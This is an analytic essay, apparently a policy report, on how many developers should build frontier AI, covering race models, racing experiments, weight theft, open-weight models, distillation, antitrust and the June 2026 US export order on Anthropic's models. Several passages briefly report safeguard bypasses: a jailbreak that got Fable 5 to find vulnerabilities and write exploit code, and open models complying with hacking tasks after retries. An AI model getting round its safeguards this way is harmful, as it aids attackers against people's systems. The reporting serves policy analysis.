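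Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to put numbers on the effect. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on getting there. A month's delay gives safety research more time. A lab accepts the delay only if the cumulative hazard falls by at least

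*nr* + κ(*n* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is that prize's share of everything at stake. The discount rate is multiplied by *n* because each lab counts only one *n*th of the hazard that its own speed adds. The other term grows because there are more rivals to take customers from. With Gan's inputs, this threshold is 5.0% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. A rule that set one pace for all of them would accept any delay that reduced the hazard by 0.25%.

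| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| One pace for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One pace for all, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model to reproduce it, so these probabilities are not forecasts. The differences between rows are more informative, though they also depend on the scenario. The third lab adds 22 percentage points and the fourth adds six. The fifth adds nothing, because labs in the model are already spending everything they can on capability research. If this is roughly right, adding a sixth American developer or merging five into four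 would make little difference to the danger.

That conclusion depends on an assumption about where the hazard comes from. In the main version of the model, five labs working at a given pace are no more dangerous in total than two. Gan also considers a version in which each lab adds its own hazard, as would happen if each training run could go wrong separately. In that version, total risk keeps rising as the number of labs grows to five, the most Gan calculates.

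### People and language models in a repeated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

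In each round, both players earned 1 unit if they chose Safe and 2 if they chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, or 50 in a tie, but could then lose everything. The chance of this was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

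Over an average game of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe could expect to earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Yet participants chose Unsafe in more than half of the early rounds, and no less often at 90% than at 60%. They chose it somewhat more often at 10%, a condition the researchers added later. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand in a separate task, didn't predict their choices.

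The opponent's last move was a better predictor. Players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This makes sense given the payoffs. At a maximum risk of 60%, a player who always chooses Safe against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe can expect about 5 units, while one who also always chooses Unsafe can expect 27.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113), and neither version was planned in advance. In the planned statistical model, even the effect of the opponent's last move fell just short of significance.

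In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, with 60 player records for each. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%, while people averaged 56%.

They also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, the closest thing to a direct test of group size. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model became steadily less safe as the group grew. But the payoffs also changed with group size. When everyone chose Safe, each player earned about 0.3 units per round in a group of three, earned nothing in a group of four, and lost 0.2 in a group of five. These races therefore can't separate any effect of having more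 rivals from the effect of a less profitable market.

The language models' choices depended heavily on the instructions. Telling a model that its executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, a small Qwen model recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time.

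These games are weak evidence about how often a real company would cut corners. The human players competed for a prize worth £2, and an accident harmed only the player who caused it. A company has regulators, a reputation and employees who may resign, and it can talk to its rivals. The tendency to match a rival's unsafe choice might carry over to companies, because the incentive to do so doesn't depend on the size of the prize.

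### Do companies lower their standards when rivals do?

Several developers have written this kind of matching into their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and remain more protective than the other developer. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had said that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Anthropic can also cite similar risks from other companies' models, if its board and trust approve.

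OpenAI's clause resembles the strategy in the experiments of starting safe and then copying the opponent. A developer using such a strategy is more likely to face a lapse by a rival if it has more rivals. If each rival independently had a 10% chance per year of a lapse serious enough to trigger the clause, a developer with one rival would have a 10% chance per year of having to decide whether to lower its own standards, and a developer with four rivals would have a 34% chance.

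Such a clause shows that a company expects pressure from its rivals, but not that it has given in to it. Outsiders would find that hard to establish, because a company that shortens its testing can usually give a technical reason. There is also some evidence of companies becoming more cautious. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make biological weapons, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, or both companies may have reached the same level of capability within two months.

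Competition can reward safety directly. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome of a race. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't invent transactions, so a developer can gain customers by testing more thoroughly. In Han and colleagues' model, safe teams do well when the final prize is far away, because income from each round then matters more and a team caught being unsafe loses that income.

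This reply works best for faults that hurt the customer. The same bank has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger make a pathogen, because almost all of the benefit goes to other people. More competition could therefore make products more reliable while doing little to prevent catastrophes.

### Slowing down without merging

If the danger comes from racing, developers could agree to slow down while remaining separate. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* whether profit-seeking firms would do this voluntarily.

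In one model, two firms can speed up or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. If the hazard is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, because each firm would rather pause and keep its profits than risk losing them. At intermediate levels, the firms may race or pause, depending on what each expects the other to do.

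Fudenberg and Koh also find that holding back is harder when firms can hide their latest models, because a firm can build up a large lead before its rival can respond. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about their rivals than when they know nothing. The findings differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use the information only to decide how much to skimp on safety. When firms can respond to each other over months or years, seeing a rival hold back makes it safer to do the same.

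So far the agreements between American developers and the government have been voluntary. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, described an August framework that lets the US government review frontier models. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which requires safety controls and audits. According to Gan, the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the pace of development.

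Safety requirements that don't limit speed may achieve less than expected. In Gan's model, requiring each of the three racing labs to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The labs give up part of the safety gain by going faster, and they spend all their remaining compute on capability research. Restraint by a single lab also achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them.

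A binding limit on speed does far better in the same model, reducing the chance of catastrophe to 6% while keeping all three labs. But to reach that figure, the labs would have to stretch an 18-month race to almost six years, and it's hard to imagine governments enforcing a limit for that long. If governments could impose a delay of only a year, the chance would be 47%, slightly lower than if the three labs merged into two. The limit would also keep a third independent developer, which could still expose wrongdoing at the others.

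Gan also finds a way to slow the race without a speed limit. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. This result leaves out foreign rivals and anyone who would misuse the findings, so it is more useful for explaining why labs race than for choosing a policy.

Foreign competition is also the main objection to a binding American rule, since Chinese developers could carry on. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, the United States could slow down somewhat without being overtaken, and removing safety rules to beat China might provoke China into racing. But China's intentions could change, so this argument supports a rule that governments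 can revise better than it supports a permanent one.

### The most optimistic developer decides

More developers can increase the risk even if none of them is racing. Suppose several developers could each release a model with a dangerous capability, and all of them honestly try to judge whether releasing it would cause more harm than good. Some will be too pessimistic and others too optimistic. If any one of them can release it without the others' agreement, the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

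If the model is too dangerous to release and each developer has an independent 5% chance of wrongly releasing it, the chance that at least one does is 23% with five developers and 64% with twenty (1 − 0.95²⁰), by the same arithmetic as in the urn comparison. To keep the overall chance at 5%, each of five developers would have to reduce its own to about 1%, and each of twenty to about 0.26%. A developer in a crowded field should therefore demand stronger evidence of safety than it would alone, even though it has less to gain commercially by waiting.

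The same five developers could make the decision safer if a release needed the approval of at least three of them. If their errors were independent, they would wrongly approve the dangerous model only about 0.1% of the time. Adding parties therefore increases the risk when each can act alone, but reduces it when they act as judges of a shared decision. Competitors might vote against a good model to protect their own sales, however, so independent outside assessors would be better placed to vote honestly.

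Developers that use the same tests will often make the same mistakes, so the true figure for five developers is probably between 5% and 23%. The harm from a mistake also depends on how the model is released. A company that sells access to a model can withdraw that access at the first sign of trouble, but nobody can recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards built into them.

### More places to steal from

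Thieves could steal a dangerous model even if its developer never releases it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), researchers at the think tank RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and judged that developers could not yet secure them against the most capable states.

Suppose each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single merged project could be four times as likely to have its weights stolen as any one of the five, and a theft would still be slightly less likely than with five developers. But a thief would get more from the merged project, because its weights would probably be the best in the world, while the weakest of five companies may have a model that is a year behind.

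The developer with the weakest security matters more than the number of developers. If four developers each have a 2% chance of theft and a fifth has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one theft is about 26%. Removing the fifth developer reduces this to 8%, but raising its security to the others' standard reduces it to 10%, almost as much. A security requirement for everyone who trains frontier models could therefore provide most of the benefit of having fewer developers. The requirement would need to be binding, because good security slows research and a developer in a close race will be tempted to cut back on it.

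Theft can also make the race more dangerous by shrinking the leader's lead. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams (Δ/*e*). With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead has a safety level of 0.8. If a rival steals enough to reduce the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster rises from 20% to 80%.

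## Can open models, public computing and competition law spread control?

Some developers publish the weights of powerful models, so anyone who downloads them controls a copy without owning any part of the company that trained it. Governments can also try to spread control by paying for computers that researchers share, or by using competition law against companies that dominate chips, cloud services or models.

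### What a downloader gets

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the practical benefits of downloadable models: users can host them privately, adapt them to particular tasks, and build on them knowing that no provider can change or retire them. For example, a hospital running downloaded weights could have kept using its model when Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 in June 2026.

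The developer of an open model still decides whether to publish the next one, and people who download the current model can't rebuild it from scratch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

Running a large model takes a lot of hardware. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 3 trillion parameters, or weights. If each takes up four bits, the model fills 1.5 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so storing a single copy takes 19 of them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that running such models at scale takes specialised clusters that most people can't afford, so governments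 can intervene at the clusters.

Most organisations that want a model this large will therefore rent it from a hosting company. They depend on the host, but they can take the same model to another host if the price rises. This gives even users who own no chips some protection against market power.

So far, most customers have stayed with closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech in which closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. Brookings blames the cost of switching, since customers build their software around one company's model. The newsletter Interconnects instead says customers stay because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Both explanations are probably true, but a competition authority could fix only the cost of switching.

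### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the date when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general capability from the firm Artificial Analysis. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives an average lag on Epoch AI's own index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cover the cybersecurity version of that index, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of spatial reasoning about furniture assembly. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes the overall measure developed by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

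| Source | Skill | Open model or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon's Ergo, on 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Digital Watch | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Leading open models, 2026 | 4.4 months |
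| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Spatial reasoning | Leading open models, September 2026 | 7 months |

Figures from launch day understate how far behind a typical user of an open model is, because the model's lag grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, started out 95 days behind. If Moonshot published those weights on 27 July as planned, K3 was 195 days behind by the time K3.1 Pro came out.

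The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, and its questions can leak into training data, so the private results are probably more accurate. Mantell and Stewart also report that open models struggled even with well-defined tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

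### Is reliance on Chinese releases diversification?

Moonshot's closest open rivals are mostly Chinese too, including DeepSeek and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. The leading American open model is Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December 2026. Mistral, in Paris, published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October.

For a user in Brazil or Germany, a Chinese open model is a real alternative to American ones, because the US government can't switch it off and the Chinese government can't recall a downloaded copy. Having several Chinese developers helps if one company fails or decides to stop publishing, but all of them would stop if the Chinese government forbade publication. A company can also delay publication, as Moonshot did when it sold access to K3.1 Pro for about a week and a half before publishing the weights.

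Raschka's figures suggest that if Chinese releases ended, the best remaining open model would be Ergo, and users would fall back by 177 − 93 = 84 days, or almost three months. That loss is modest as long as Amazon keeps publishing. Amazon has a reason to continue because it profits from renting out the chips that run Ergo, but it may have less reason to give models away if no Chinese competitor does. Amazon also supplies Anthropic and owns part of it, so Ergo adds a model without adding a company that is independent of the existing developers.

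Access to Chinese models also depends on the user's own government. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Most companies would obey a ban, even though it wouldn't erase any weights.

### Distillation and the dispute over it

Chinese developers may themselves depend on American ones through distillation. The developer of the student model sends a stronger teacher model many prompts *x* and collects its answers *y*, often keeping only those that pass a check. It then trains the student to make each answer more probable, by minimising

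−Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁),

where *yₜ* is the answer's *t*-th token (a word or part of one). The student learns from finished solutions, so its developer saves much of the cost of finding them through experiments and human labour.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. In a joint advisory on 8 September, three US agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, according to MeriTalk. CyberScoop reports that the companies allegedly spread millions of requests across different accounts and platforms.

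The US and Chinese governments both accept distillation as a legitimate technique. They disagree mainly about whether the companies used disguised accounts and broke terms of service that forbid customers to build competing models through distillation. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the advisory recognises distillation as a legitimate research technique. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended it as standard practice, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026).

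It is harder to establish how much of China's progress distillation explains. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The quantities involved support the second view. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens, so 15 billion distilled tokens would equal a thousandth of its training data. That much data could greatly improve an existing model, but a developer would still need the chips and skill to train that model in the first place.

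Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that capabilities gained through distillation may not last because American companies will get better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was weak at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. American companies try to block such answers, so a model trained on their models' output would have few to learn from. K3.1 Pro has since done much better on hacking tests, though not the same ones. If distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress, China's lag should widen as American companies block more of it. It hadn't by November, but K3.1 Pro may have finished most of its training before the defences improved.

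Those defences can also increase the leading developers' power, because a company that decides who may learn from its model can slow down a university as well as a foreign rival. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen answers for users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected.

### What an open release adds to the danger

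Developers of closed models can watch for misuse, ban users and repair weaknesses after release. Developers who publish a model's weights permanently give up these abilities for that model. Users can remove the remaining safeguards, which are often weak even when left in place. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but usually complied after a few more attempts. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

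A developer can instead try to remove a dangerous skill before release. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, but considerable hacking ability remained. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts because of such skills. Kimi took over a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, against two of ten for Mythos 5, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Each success cost about $42. The difference of one success means little. The networks had no human defenders, so neither result shows that the models could break into a well-protected company.

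An experiment with real software is more worrying. When a browser's makers publish a security fix before users receive it, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) describes how GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. This was a controlled test, so it is evidence that criminals could carry out such attacks, but not that they have.

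The marginal-risk test, which Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024, measures how much releasing an open model raises the probability of a particular harm, taking into account search engines, closed models, other open models and existing defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro should be compared mainly with GLM-5.3 and the closed models that criminals can actually use. Mythos 5 matters little to this comparison because few criminals could get access to it.

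Supporters of open models can use this test to show that a release changes little. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes further and argues that open models have made it pointless to restrict closed ones. But a delay can still protect people by giving defenders time to repair vulnerable systems. If they repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months, 25% are still vulnerable after four months and about 9% after seven. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the hacking abilities of today's closed frontier models in 2027, so defenders may have a year or less.

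The test can also miss risk that builds up when releases follow one another quickly. If each of ten releases adds one percentage point to the risk, each looks only slightly riskier than the one before, but together they add ten points. A regulator would need to compare each model with a fixed starting point as well as with its predecessor.

Recent events haven't settled how large the marginal risk is. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his support for open models after a wave of serious software flaws in October 2026. The Next Web reported that researchers found the best-known flaw, in the programming language PHP, with help from closed models from OpenAI and Google, so open models didn't cause that discovery. They could still help attackers exploit a flaw once it becomes public.

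### Training over the internet

People who download open models would depend less on Moonshot and Amazon if they could pool their own chips to train the next model. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation links several distant data centres, from decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute chips and nobody is in charge.

Both kinds can use the same method. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on different data, and then the sites combine their changes. Conventional training combines changes at every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer algorithms let each site take hundreds of steps before combining, which can cut communication by a factor of 500.

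By mid-2025, the start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had each trained small models, with around 10 billion parameters, on chips on different continents. These models did worse on tests than others of similar size. The computers training Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3, released that November, by further training a Chinese open-weight model on 512 chips in one cluster.

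Size is an obstacle because larger models have larger updates to send. At two bytes per parameter, an update to a 10-billion-parameter model is 20 gigabytes, which takes about 27 minutes to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second. An update to a 3-trillion-parameter model would take more than five days. Compression would shorten these times, but each site would still need enough memory for the whole model, unless the sites split the model between them and communicated much more often.

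Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead because they can adopt any technique that works. If a new method doubles what everyone's chips can do, a company with a thousand times as many chips as the volunteers still has a thousand times their computing power. The largest companies may even gain more than smaller groups from better long-distance training, because electricity supply limits the size of a single data centre and this training lets a company combine several.

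A fully decentralised training project would have no owner who could abuse it. Unlike the other ways of spreading control, it would also have nobody who could shut it down if the model turned out to be dangerous.

### How much computing does the public have?

In 2023 a US government task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing time and data. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is equal to the whole six-year budget every 19 days. The pilot that opened in 2024 was much smaller than the task force's plan and relied partly on computing donated by companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia.

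The gap in hardware is similar. Isambard-AI, which Britain opened to researchers in 2025, has 5,448 chips, each roughly equivalent to an H100. By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI had about 320 times as much compute at the end of that year.

Public computers can still produce independent models. Swiss universities used one to train Apertus, and Mozilla notes that they released its weights, data and training code. Outsiders can therefore inspect how it was built, which they can't do with Kimi. But Apertus's larger version has 70 billion parameters, about a fortieth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

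Konwinski accepts that a public research commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. He hopes scarcity would lead its researchers to new designs and safety methods that companies overlook. They could also examine open models for hidden loyalties. This requires access to the weights but far less compute than training a frontier model. A government that wanted to spread control over the frontier itself would have to spend on the scale of OpenAI and concentrate the money on a few projects chosen by its funding agency.

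### What competition authorities have done

Competition authorities can block a merger, punish a dominant company for excluding rivals, or order it to change its contracts. Merger review normally applies only when one company gains a certain degree of influence over another, so large investments that carry few or no voting rights can fall outside it.

| Case | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm | US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The FTC sued, and Nvidia gave up in February 2022 |
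| Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's staff | UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Cleared, September 2024 |
| Amazon's partnership with Anthropic | CMA | Outside merger rules because Anthropic was too small in Britain, September 2024 |
| Google's partnership with Anthropic | CMA | Outside merger rules because Google lacked material influence, November 2024 |
| Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI | CMA | Outside merger rules because Microsoft had influence but had not gained control, March 2025 |
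| Google's monopoly in search | US federal court | No forced sale of Chrome, but no exclusive distribution deals for search or the Gemini app, September 2025 |
| WhatsApp's exclusion of rival AI chatbots | Italian competition authority | Interim order to suspend the terms, December 2025 |

The authorities did most where they could apply familiar rules. Nvidia wanted to buy the whole of Arm, whose designs its competitors use, so the threat to competition was easy to explain. The cloud partnerships were less familiar, and the CMA left all three in place. During its 15-month inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI, OpenAI negotiated more freedom to use other suppliers, which probably did more for the company's independence than the inquiry did.

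An FTC staff report on the same three partnerships, published in January 2025, found that the cloud companies had obtained rights to revenue, consultation and, in some cases, exclusivity, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. The report made these terms public but didn't change them.

The US antitrust case over Google's search business came closest to separating a cloud company from an AI developer. In November 2024 the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that it would lose a source of capital, and the department dropped the demand in March 2025, which left Google free to invest more.

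Interoperability rules are less drastic. Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to remove obstacles to switching, and from January 2027 it will bar them from charging customers to leave. These rules help a business move its data, but a frontier developer that leaves Google's cloud must still find hundreds of thousands of chips elsewhere.

Separating cloud services from model development would remove the cloud owner's motive to favour its own models. Suppose Google refused to rent chips to Anthropic, and Anthropic lost $10 billion in profit as a result. If Google's models captured 30% of that profit, Google would gain $3 billion. If it also lost $2 billion in profit from rent, it would still come out $1 billion ahead. But Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so it would also bear $1.34 billion of Anthropic's loss and end up $340 million worse off. In this hypothetical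 case, forcing Google to sell its stake but letting it keep both businesses would make Anthropic less secure. Splitting off Google DeepMind would protect Anthropic better, because the remaining cloud company would gain nothing from refusing. DeepMind would then have to rent its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

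## Could other countries build frontier models, alone or together?

Even the strongest competition remedy would leave the leading developers in the United States and China, whose governments can decide who may use the models. In June 2026 the US government withheld two American models from the rest of the world for 18 days, and politicians in several countries responded by calling for frontier models of their own. Some want their country to build one alone, while others want middle powers to pool their chips, researchers and money. Middle powers are countries that have real AI resources but cannot match the United States or China on their own.

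### The June 2026 export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. Three days later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it would need a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. He cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology with possible intelligence uses.

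The order took effect immediately, and Americans lost access to both models too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open model that no American order could have withdrawn. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order did very little to limit what attackers could do.

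OpenAI faced a milder version of the same pressure. It said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Bloomberg counted 20 of them, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases "our strongest model yet"*.

Lutnick relaxed the order on Anthropic in two steps. On 26 June he let a list of named organisations and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in return to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke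 its promises or circumstances changed, so customers abroad regained access with no guarantee of keeping it.

Many European politicians called the order a "kill switch". IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that this misreads the government's motive, and that officials used export controls to deal with a safety problem because no other legal tool was immediately available. This seems plausible, since Americans lost the models too. But a country can depend on a supplier's government even if that government means it no harm. The decision also needed very few people. S&P Global (2026) reported that a senior Commerce official told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require such a review.

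### What other governments did next

Allies first tried to negotiate. The European Commission held talks with the White House about access, and the British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among the organisations that lost access.

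Europeans disagreed about what to do in the longer term. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, some researchers want massive joint investment in European AI, while others think Europe can't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports two other suggestions. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, preferred smaller and more efficient models, and doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost.

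On 3 June, nine days before the order, the Commission had proposed laws meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The whole package aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission hasn't confirmed who will pay.

In September the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Such a body could let them influence how developers test their models, but it wouldn't provide a model to use if the United States withheld its own.

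### Building alone: India and the United Arab Emirates

India and the UAE have gone further than most middle powers toward building frontier models. India has a very large pool of engineers but a modest budget, while the UAE has few engineers but several of the world's richest state funds.

In 2024 the Indian government approved about $1.25 billion over five years for its IndiaAI Mission. That is 2.5% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 alone. By late 2025 the mission had made about 38,000 chips available to researchers and companies at subsidised prices. Even if each chip matched an H100, together they would amount to about 2% of OpenAI's compute at the time. The start-up Sarvam AI used some of these chips to train a 105-billion-parameter model from scratch, which it presented in February 2026. The model is designed for Indian languages, which foreign developers have often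 served badly. It has less than 4% as many parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The UAE has released open models that relied on American and Chinese technology. In 2023, its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, one of the most capable open models at the time, which it trained on Nvidia chips rented from Amazon's cloud. In 2025, an Abu Dhabi university and the state-backed technology group G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on the weights of Alibaba's Qwen.

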